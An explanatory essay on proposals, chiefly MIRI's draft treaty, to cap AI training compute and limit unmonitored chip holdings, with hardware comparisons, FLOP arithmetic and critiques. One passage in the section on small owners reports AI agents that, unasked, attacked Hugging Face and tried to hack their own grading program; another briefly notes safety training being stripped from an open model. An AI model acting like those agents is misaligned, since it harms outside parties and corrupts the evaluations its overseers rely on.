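# Proposals to restrict private access to AI chips and centralise control of computing power

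## Chips, computing power and what the proposals would control

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would have governments limit how many high-performance chips anyone may hold without supervision, cap the computation used to train a single AI model, and gather most AI chips in facilities that inspectors can monitor. The main motive is fear of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, though the same measures could appeal to people who worry more about war, mass unemployment or misuse.

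The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. It contains a full treaty text, with commentary, for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

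The main drafts, as they stand, limit collections of chips and would not ban gaming cards. Under the MIRI text, a set of chips must be declared and monitored once its capacity exceeds that of 16 NVIDIA H100s, a data-centre chip that costs about as much as a car. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggested a threshold of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. A single gaming card is far below both thresholds. The RTX 5090, the top gaming card in NVIDIA's 2025 range, has about 0.42 of an H100's speed, so the MIRI limit would have to fall about 38-fold before one card exceeded it.

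The card is exempt because its computing capacity is small, not because somebody bought it to play games. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other chips because of how the chips work, so they count total capacity and ignore what the hardware was sold for.

### Why one chip serves both games and AI

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. GPUs were first made to draw images. A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels, a game redraws them dozens of times a second, and the arithmetic is much the same for neighbouring pixels, but with different numbers. A central processor (CPU) has a modest number of powerful cores, each able to work through a varied list of instructions. NVIDIA's newest server CPU has 88 cores, while its RTX 5090 GPU has 21,760 far simpler ones.

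Neural networks suit the same hardware. The network behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and running it mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. Most of those multiplications don't depend on one another, so a GPU can do thousands at once. NVIDIA's recent gaming cards also contain Tensor Cores, which specialise in this kind of multiplication and addition. NVIDIA's technical paper on the RTX 4090, its top gaming card of 2022, describes Tensor Cores as critical to both training and running neural networks. It also lists the 8-bit arithmetic engine of the H100's generation among the card's features.

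Gamers use all this, mostly without noticing. With a feature called DLSS, the card draws each frame at low resolution and a neural network fills in the missing detail; later versions generate whole frames. With a newer technique, the Neural Radiance Cache, the card follows each ray of light for one bounce and a small network estimates the rest. According to NVIDIA, the card trains that network on live game data during play. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, so on a literal reading, playing a game that uses this technique would count as a training run, though one too small to need reporting. A rule against "AI training" on private machines would also cover such games if it had no size threshold.

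### Training, inference and the arithmetic of FLOP

Training builds or changes a model. The computer runs examples through the network, measures the error, slightly adjusts the parameters and repeats, for weeks or months for the largest models. Training also includes adjusting a finished model for a new task, which engineers call fine-tuning or post-training. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or sharpen an image, without changing its parameters. A company trains a model once or a few times, then runs inference for as long as the model has users.

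The amount of calculation has a unit, the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. The speed of a chip is a rate, FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The two abbreviations look almost the same and people mix them up constantly, but they differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. Chips are fast enough that the usual unit is the TFLOP/s, a trillion operations per second. One formula connects the quantities:

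**operations = chips × speed × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a real job achieves. It falls below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate the cost of training runs, and that will do for an example. Take 1,000 H100s, each with a top speed of 990 TFLOP/s, and run them for 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds:

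1,000 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.5 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a little above the MIRI draft's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for training a new model. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the draft's estimates, or roughly 3,100 H100s running for the same month.

By the same formula, one RTX 5090 at the same 50% would need about 150 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. It would need a year and a half to reach even 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft leaves training unrestricted. Keeping both the number of chips and their speed low therefore limits training, because a forbidden run would take too long to be worth attempting.

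### Gaming cards and data-centre chips compared

Chips are hard to compare because makers advertise whichever number is largest. NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chip is more than twice as fast as its $2,000 RTX 5090 card at the same 16-bit precision, but the card has the higher advertised speed. NVIDIA's product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, lists 3,352 trillion AI operations per second for the card, while its H100 page lists 1,979 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The card's figure is for 4-bit numbers, which are less detailed than 16-bit numbers and quicker to multiply. Both figures also assume sparsity, which doubles the advertised speed by letting the chip skip certain multiplications by zero; the GPU vendor Spheron labels the H100's 1,979 accordingly. With 16-bit numbers and no skipping (the "dense" speed), the card manages 419 TFLOP/s and the H100 about 990.

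All speeds in the table are dense 16-bit speeds. The technical figures come from NVIDIA for the two gaming cards, the H100 and Rubin, its current data-centre chip. The H100 speed is half the figure on NVIDIA's page, to remove sparsity. The launch prices come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Ada Lovelace GPU Secrets* for the RTX 4090 and TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* (2025) for its successor. NVIDIA's H100 page gives no price, so the table uses one-sixteenth of the $500,000 that Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s.

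| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 (SXM) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Gaming PCs | Gaming PCs | Data centres | Data centres |
| Speed, 16-bit dense | 330 TFLOP/s | 419 TFLOP/s | 990 TFLOP/s | 4,000 TFLOP/s |
| Memory | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.0 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Fastest link to other chips | PCIe Gen 4 | PCIe Gen 5 | NVLink, 900 GB/s | NVLink, 3,000 GB/s |
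| Price | $1,599 at launch | $1,999 at launch | About $31,000 | No list price |

In raw speed, an H100 is only two or three times as fast as a gaming card, but the gap is wider in practice. When a chip adds up thousands of products, it can keep the running total in 16 bits or, for greater accuracy, in 32 bits. Training large models usually calls for 32 bits, which halves the gaming cards' speed to 165 TFLOP/s for the RTX 4090 and 209.5 TFLOP/s for the RTX 5090.

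Memory matters because a chip works fast only on data stored close by. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits each. That is more than four times what an RTX 5090 can hold and too much for one H100, though a single Rubin chip can hold it easily. Hobbyists get round this by storing the parameters in fewer bits, which lowers quality somewhat. At 4 bits the same model needs 35 GB, still slightly more than the RTX 5090's 32 GB.

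Gaming cards fall furthest behind in the links between chips. A large training run splits one model across hundreds or thousands of chips, which must exchange results continually. The H100 has a dedicated connection for this, NVLink, that carries 900 GB/s. The gaming cards have only the ordinary PCIe slot, which carries 128 GB/s. The computer maker Puget Systems, in its listing *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB 16123*, marks the card's multi-GPU technology "Not Available". An owner can still put several cards in one machine and divide work among them, but on a big shared job they will spend more of their time waiting, which lowers utilisation in the formula.

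At launch prices, however, matching an H100's 16-bit speed with RTX 5090 gaming cards cost about $4,800, compared with about $31,000 for the H100 itself. A buyer who cared only about peak operations per dollar would have bought gaming cards. This is a good reason for a treaty not to exempt consumer GPUs as a category, because doing so would leave the cheapest computing power on the market outside the rules.

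The chips are also sold differently. Anyone can buy an RTX 5090 in a shop and install it at home. The SXM version of the H100 goes into servers that hold four or eight, and NVIDIA's sales department sells Rubin chips in racks of 72. One rack has the 16-bit speed of about 290 H100s, or nearly 690 RTX 5090s.

### H100-equivalents and Total Processing Performance

Chips differ so much in computing power that a limit on their number would make little sense. Scher and colleagues instead measure capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to 990 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and add up the values for all the chips in a collection. An RTX 4090 is 0.33 H100-equivalents, an RTX 5090 is 0.42 and a Rubin chip is about 4.

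They also give the unit in the terms of US export rules, which grade chips by Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, without sparsity. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, hence the 2. The bit length is that of the numbers going into the multiplication. The H100's 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits are 495 trillion such steps, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. A quicker way to the same answer is to multiply TFLOP/s by bits. (Readers of the draft will also meet 15,840 as the combined speed, in TFLOP/s, of 16 H100s. That is a coincidence: 990 times 16 chips happens to equal 990 times 16 bits.)

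Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its arithmetic, which puts fast, low-precision arithmetic and slow, high-precision arithmetic on one scale. The RTX 5090 does 419 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, 838 at 8 and 1,676 at 4, and each of those gives a TPP of about 6,704. The newest chips no longer give the same TPP at every precision. NVIDIA's Rubin heavily favours low precision, so its 4,000 TFLOP/s at 16 bits give a TPP of 64,000, while its 17,500 at 8 bits give 140,000. A Rubin chip therefore equals four H100s if measured at 16 bits and almost nine if measured at 8. The MIRI draft defines the H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed "or" by TPP, as if the two always gave the same result, and a real treaty would have to choose one. Scher and colleagues do describe their numbers as best guesses and leave much of the detail to annexes and a technical body.

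Both measures are based only on speed. The authors accept that memory also matters, but think it matters less than operations per second. As a result, the unit overrates gaming cards. Thirty-eight RTX 5090s count for slightly more than 16 H100s under the treaty, although the H100s would be much better for training a large model because they have NVLink and more than twice the memory per chip.

### Rules on use, on possession and on sale

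Much of the confusion about who would lose what comes from treating three kinds of rule as one, all of which appear in the MIRI draft.

A limit on use, such as the training cap, forbids a particular use of chips, whoever owns them. A start-up that rents 1,000 H100s from a cloud company for a month to train one new model would break the 10²⁴ FLOP cap, even though it owns no chips. Another customer could rent the same machines for just as long to run an existing model and stay within the cap.

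A limit on possession applies to how much computing capacity sits in one place or on one network outside monitored facilities, regardless of how the owner uses it. For example, an animation studio that used 40 RTX 5090s only to draw cartoon frames would have almost 17 H100-equivalents in its machine room. Under the definition Scher and colleagues give, chips above the threshold need monitoring if someone *could* configure them for AI, so the studio would be over the limit, though an animator with one RTX 5090 at home would not.

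Controls on sale or export apply to the seller. A distributor might need a government licence before shipping H100s to a buyer abroad, and under the MIRI draft, countries outside the treaty could not get AI chips. These controls don't affect a person who already has a card in a home computer, since nothing is being sold or exported.

The rules use different measures of computing power. A training cap limits total FLOP, a possession limit applies to the combined FLOP/s of a collection of chips, and the US export rules use the TPP of each chip. A gaming card can therefore be fast enough to need an export licence, as some already are, and still be legal to own.

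## The argument for controlling AI through hardware

All three kinds of rule rest on the same argument, which has five premises:

1. The most dangerous AI needs very large amounts of computing power, or compute.
2. Governments can detect, count and withhold chips, which they can't do with data or algorithms.
3. Few firms make the chips, so control is feasible.
4. The harm is grave enough to justify restricting owners who have done nothing wrong.
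5. Milder measures would not be enough.

The second and third premises come from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), whose 19 authors work at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. MIRI's case for a treaty also depends on the last two premises. Sastry and colleagues don't go that far, and they recommend that governments leave consumer hardware out of compute governance as far as possible. A reader can therefore accept the first three premises and still think that the state should not regulate anybody's gaming PC.

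### Does dangerous AI need a lot of compute?

For more than a decade, AI developers got better models largely by using more compute. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable AI systems grew 350-million-fold in 13 years, doubling about every six months. Operations per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. They kept buying chips because the extra compute improved their models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size rise, though these laws are much less reliable for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill.

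In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker disputes that this makes compute a good measure of danger. She points to small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM with 4.5% of its parameters. She credits better data and training methods. The comparisons are somewhat weaker than they look, because a model's parameter count doesn't determine how much compute it uses. A small model trained on far more text can take as much computation as a large one trained on less.

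Her complaint about the thresholds themselves is harder to answer. The EU's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. Neither gives a reason for its number. If a threshold is too low, it covers more models than regulators can oversee. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above the EU's line by the end of 2028. If the threshold is too high, the rule has no practical effect. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, so they propose a low cap.

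Inference has since become a bigger problem for the first premise. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem at length before answering, and they tend to do better with more computation. Toby Ord's rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) is that a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. Using 10,000 times the inference compute (four tenfold increases) is therefore equivalent to 2.8 tenfold increases in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would then perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷, and a cap on training compute would not cover any of the added inference.

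Ord acknowledges that many techniques reach a plateau after which more computation doesn't help, but the plateaus were moving quickly when he wrote. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists inference among the gaps in training thresholds. It also lists distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

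All this weakens training caps much more than possession limits, because inference needs chips too. A gaming card that could answer a question in one second would take almost three hours if the answer required 10,000 times as much computation. Ord expects heavy inference to make freely downloadable models less useful to the people who download them, and less dangerous. However, inference is easy to split between sites because separate questions can go to separate machines, whereas training a large model works best with all the chips in one building.

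The premise fails for some narrower dangers, which need little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Researchers used $200 and one GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model that Meta had published for anyone to download. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute governance can't reliably prevent such cases. A government that wanted to use hardware controls to prevent the removal of safety training would have to restrict single GPUs, and it would do better to regulate the release of the model.

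The premise holds up best as a claim about who first creates the most capable general models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the leading language models of the GPT-4 period were consistently the ones trained with the most compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend the use of compute on roughly this basis, as one tool that regulators should combine with others, such as tests of what a model can do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) replies to Hooker that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate AI systems well.

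But these papers mostly defend something milder than a ban. The *Pitfalls* paper considers rules such as registration, where a badly chosen threshold means some paperwork for a developer. For rules that stop people from deploying a model, it calls for careful cost-benefit analysis. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further, arguing that compute is too poor a proxy to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, which is how MIRI's cap would use it.

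The best answer from supporters of a halt is that the alternatives are worse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), another proposal for pausing AI, argues that tests of dangerous capabilities can't catch failures that nobody thought to test for, while compute can at least be measured before the model exists. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one set at a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures. A threshold of this kind would suit a reporting rule aimed at the leading developers but not a halt, because it would rise if every developer's models became more dangerous together.

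### Why chips are easier to control than code

Three physical properties of chips support the second premise. Large collections of chips are detectable because they need big buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds one can stop everyone else from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and capacity in use by one user is unavailable to others. Finally, chips are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed.

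Chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or talent, the other inputs to AI. Once somebody publishes a method, others can easily copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Skilled researchers are scarce, but talent is hard to measure, and a free society doesn't let the state decide what its scientists may think about.

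Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, another scarce physical input that takes long and expensive processing and that inspectors can measure. They admit the analogy is imperfect, since enriched uranium has few uses and a capable AI model has many. The comparison is even weaker for private owners, who may use their chips for gaming but have no personal use for enriched uranium.

Most of the evidence that computing sites can be detected is about enormous ones, and it gets weaker as the limit falls. The MIRI draft requires monitoring above sixteen H100s, which fit in two servers. At Sastry and colleagues' figure of 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, those draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as a small apartment block. The Amazon machine is 1,250 times as large. Satellite images can show a data centre, though some operators might hide theirs underground or inside a factory.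 They won't show two servers in a basement, let alone a few dozen gaming cards spread over an office.

The 2023 executive order avoided this difficulty by setting a much higher threshold. It required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed and more than 6,000 times the MIRI level. Sastry and colleagues point to this kind of industrial threshold as a model because no consumer, university lab or start-up comes near it.

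Finding chips also doesn't reveal what they are being used for. Chips receive low-level instructions, and most data centres run a mixture of AI and other work. To learn more, a government would need either reports from the operator or monitoring equipment, and both can expose private information. Unlike a limit on possessing chips, a cap on training would require these checks.

### From lithography to packaging

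An AI chip starts as a design. According to figures Sastry and colleagues collected from about 2020 to 2023, NVIDIA had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs. NVIDIA pays a contract manufacturer, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC, to make the chips.

There, a lithography machine prints the circuit pattern with light onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and other machines etch the pattern and add material, layer after layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. One company in the world, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and finer in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. (The nanometre figure is a label for the generation of the technology and no longer corresponds to the size of anything on the chip.)

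The finished wafer is cut into separate chips, which are then tested and packaged. Packaging means mounting the chip on a base with the electrical connections it needs. In the most advanced AI chips, the package also holds the memory. The packaged chips go into servers, and most of those servers go into data centres whose owners rent them out.

To track new AI chips, a government could therefore start with very few companies. Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry in which makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip. They argue that a secret factory would find it very hard to make anything close to the most advanced chips because it would need the same machines, but note that some people think factories could make high-end chips without EUV, though significantly less efficiently. Controls also give a country a reason to build its own supply chain.

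The registry would be manageable partly because AI chips are rare. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of the high-end chips made in 2022. The rest included the processors in phones, computers and games consoles. A registry that covered gaming cards would have to track many more items through shops and second-hand sales, to owners who move house and don't keep records.

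A concentrated supply chain also helps a government control only those chips that have not yet been sold. For existing hardware, it provides sales records at most, so the government has to rely on declarations, inspections and intelligence work.

### A 10% risk and an owner who has done nothing wrong

The law usually lets people own dangerous things and punishes them if they cause harm. Sastry and colleagues accept an exception for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards, and human extinction is clearly one of those. So the fourth premise depends on how likely extinction is and how much a given restriction would reduce that risk.

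Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that even this is unacceptable. They say governments take strict precautions in the nuclear industry against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The arithmetic supports their argument if one accepts the estimate. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, and a sceptic who cut the figure to 1% would still expect 80 million.

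The claim rests on a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome (the example given was human extinction) if somebody builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. "Many" is fair, but they were a minority, and not all of them were answering a question about extinction alone. The 10% also summarises informed opinions, so it is not comparable to a failure rate for reactors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which favours a pause, acknowledges that advanced AI lacks the historical data and known failure modes that make risk in aviation measurable.

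Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, objects to treating the risk as a fixed number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) compares that view to rolling "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the danger depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He thinks the risks can become very small with the right choices. Scher and colleagues count him as supporting their case because he has given 10–25% odds of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. His estimate is compatible with his objection, since a person can put the risk at 25% on the present course and still believe that better conduct would lower it.

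Amodei has also complained that some of the people most worried about AI demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects this as a false account of what they said and did, and thinks Amodei attacks a straw man in places. Both men have a point about evidence, because waiting for proof of an extinction risk could mean waiting too long, but a rule that needs no proof could justify restricting almost anything.

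Even if the chance of extinction from superintelligence is 10%, it doesn't follow that a private owner, such as a studio with 40 gaming cards, adds noticeably to it. The case for restricting the studio depends on how much that would reduce the risk after governments have already restricted the large developers. The survey didn't cover this, and it can't be worked out from the 10% figure.

### Rules for frontier developers only

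Scher and colleagues list several milder plans: licensing AI developers, strengthening defences early, building advanced AI in one joint international project, or racing ahead while slowing rivals. They reject all of them because, they argue, nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, or make it reliably pursue what humans want. A licensing office, for example, can't check for alignment if no expert knows how to achieve it. This is a good argument if they are right about alignment, but they say their draft doesn't fully defend that claim.

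Amodei's proposal is the most prominent recent alternative. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, calls for slower progress in three steps:

- Companies at the frontier (those building the most capable models) would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
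- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The sequel, from November, outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of frontier development. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. None of the three steps would restrict what a gamer, a hobbyist or an animation studio may own. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies not at the frontier.

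Amodei has an obvious interest in the answer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but questions whether the industry should police itself. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's best practice is "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, and that the company encourages others to race by racing itself. Karpf's objection calls for public regulation of frontier companies. Only Mowshowitz's lends support to the fifth premise, though it concerns what happens inside the largest laboratories.

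Milder measures also face resistance from governments. Alberto Romero reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. But since then, according to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, has advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation. He also welcomed a US–China hotline for reporting incidents. If governments find even these measures difficult, a treaty that also requires counting the chips in private offices will be harder to reach.

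### Whether small owners belong in the rules

One of Amodei's two reasons for writing in September was an incident in July 2026. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody had asked them to attack those targets. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could turn much of the internet into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He says similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

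These incidents came from large developers with some of the world's most capable models. They are good evidence for supervising frontier companies first, but they do not directly support a limit on small owners. A possession limit would not have kept the agents away from OpenAI, which would need large facilities under any of these plans. A treaty with inspectors in those facilities might have helped, but so might Amodei's embedded evaluators.

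However, the absence of hobbyists from the list is weak evidence that they are safe, because they had neither OpenAI's newest models nor the hardware to run a swarm of that size. If such models become cheap to train or easy to copy, the next incident could start with a much smaller operator.

MIRI objects to frontier-only rules because knowledge and hardware spread, so if only the leaders stop, the next group catches up and becomes the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, they estimate that somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They add that delay makes hardware proliferation and a looser supply chain more likely. Better algorithms also make catching up easier, because they reduce the compute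 needed for a given capability.

The disagreement with Amodei is therefore largely about time. He thinks that even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and in that time only other companies and states with thousands of chips could catch up. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt may have to last for decades. By then it becomes much more plausible that a cluster the size of the animation studio's could do something dangerous, and a government that had not kept track of such clusters would have trouble finding them. The case for limiting small owners is weak if the delay is short, and even if it is long, the case applies to clusters well before it applies to a single gaming card.

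## Limits on training and on unmonitored chips

Since 2023, proposals to halt or slow AI through hardware have set very different thresholds for separating dangerous clusters from harmless machines. The highest proposed limit on a training run is a thousand times the lowest, and some proposals set no limit on how many chips a person may own.

### From tracking every GPU to counting sixteen H100s

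The first and broadest demand came in March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote an article for *TIME*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and put a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. The ceiling would fall over the years as training methods improved, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He gave no numbers. He also wrote "Track all GPUs sold", which, taken literally, covers every gaming card. None of the later proposals does. But tracking would only record sales, so gamers could still keep their cards.

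Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft treaty written at the AI company Conjecture, proposed the first numerical thresholds. States would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. Anyone developing or using a system above 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they were following safety rules. States would also report where they had large concentrations of advanced chips, but Miotti didn't define "large" or limit how many chips anyone could own.

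Miotti's proposed treaty would also affect private individuals, because states would have to prohibit the "possession and use" of systems above its compute limit as well as their development. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. A hobbyist who kept a copy would be breaking the law, whatever chips were in the computer. So would anyone using GPT-4, which was already on the market and took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti may not have intended this, since his summary of the treaty mentions only development.

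The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes the highest limits in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap the total computation that goes into any AI model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP and limit a running model to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Companies would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The rate limit applies to inference, which ordinary training caps leave out.

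Aguirre's reporting level for speed is equivalent to about 1,000 H100s running one system at full speed, and his cap is equivalent to about 100,000. He expects the requirements to apply to a few major companies. He also warns that as chips get faster, fixed limits would cover smaller and smaller clusters and eventually perhaps single GPUs. That is a long way off for gaming GPUs, since it would take about 2,400 RTX 5090s to reach even the reporting level.

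In an online answer to readers of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their proposal would make it illegal for an individual to have more than, "say", eight unmonitored H100s. Nine would cost at least $270,000, and their owner could presumably go on using them under supervision. Eight H100s are about as fast as 19 RTX 5090s, which together cost about $38,000 at launch.

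The draft treaty on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, raised the limit on unmonitored chips from 8 to 16. A footnote describes the book's limit as a "clearly-safe limit" and the new one as "likely still safe for some time yet". In November 2025 Scher and colleagues kept the limit of 16 and the same limits on training, but made permission to train harder to get. A developer could previously treat 30 days of silence from the international agency as approval, unless the agency had asked for more time, but under the November text silence counts as a refusal.

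### What the MIRI draft would allow people to train

The November draft sets three training thresholds. They apply to anyone who trains a model, including companies, universities and private individuals, whether or not they own the chips.

| Size of training run | First training of a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
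| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

A developer who planned a run in the monitored band would first have to give the agreement's technical body all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China, present at the site, would then have to approve the run in writing, and either country could refuse. The inspectors would also check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Once training started, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model, and could order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

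This would put quite small projects under heavy supervision. In a post explaining the thresholds, MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs around a million dollars. A 10²² FLOP run would cost a hundredth of that, so American and Chinese inspectors would review the code for jobs costing about $10,000. The technical body could make exceptions for fields such as self-driving cars and medical technology, including for runs above the ban threshold.

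The draft sets a lower limit on further training because many powerful models are already available. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released many of them for anyone to download. Nobody can now stop people from running these models, but a government might still stop people from substantially improving them. The draft therefore treats any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which it caps at 10²³ FLOP.

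How much the post-training ceiling would restrict fine-tuning depends on the model. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, 1% is about 4 × 10²² FLOP, which would be legal with approval. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 1% is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fifty times the ceiling.

The draft counts total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers couldn't get under a threshold by switching to less precise numbers. For example, a trillion 8-bit operations would still count as a trillion.

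### Why the ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP

MIRI would rather limit what a model can do than the compute used to train it, but nobody can reliably measure a model's abilities before training. It wants a low limit on compute mainly because nobody knows how much a superintelligence would need. It compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

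The limit is therefore deliberately set below the amount of computation the industry already uses. Training DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent. It set limits so far below the size of existing fleets that the signatories had to scrap dozens of capital ships. MIRI's draft is less severe in this respect, because existing models could stay in use.

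A reader of the MIRI post compared the ban with current law. The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, while the EU's threshold is 10²⁵ and California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model at 10²⁶. The ban would also forbid training above its threshold, whereas both laws allow it but impose duties on developers. The reader expected these differences to make the proposal hard to win support for, and suspected, as MIRI did, that legislators had chosen their numbers for political reasons.

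A secondary reason for the wide margin is that MIRI imagines a delay of one to two years before the agreement starts. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began could then match one that needs three to nine times as much today. Miotti had proposed the same 10²⁴ figure two years earlier, when, by that estimate, a model trained with that much compute would have been much less capable.

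MIRI acknowledges that these thresholds involve two gambles. The first is that 10²⁴ FLOP won't be enough to build a superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement starts. The second is that secret research won't reduce the computation needed to 10²² FLOP. MIRI proposes banning some AI research to address the second risk.

### From a training cap to a limit on chips

Scher and colleagues chose the possession limit so that an illegal training run on unmonitored chips would take impractically long. Their calculation turns round the earlier formula for operations:

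**time = operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)**

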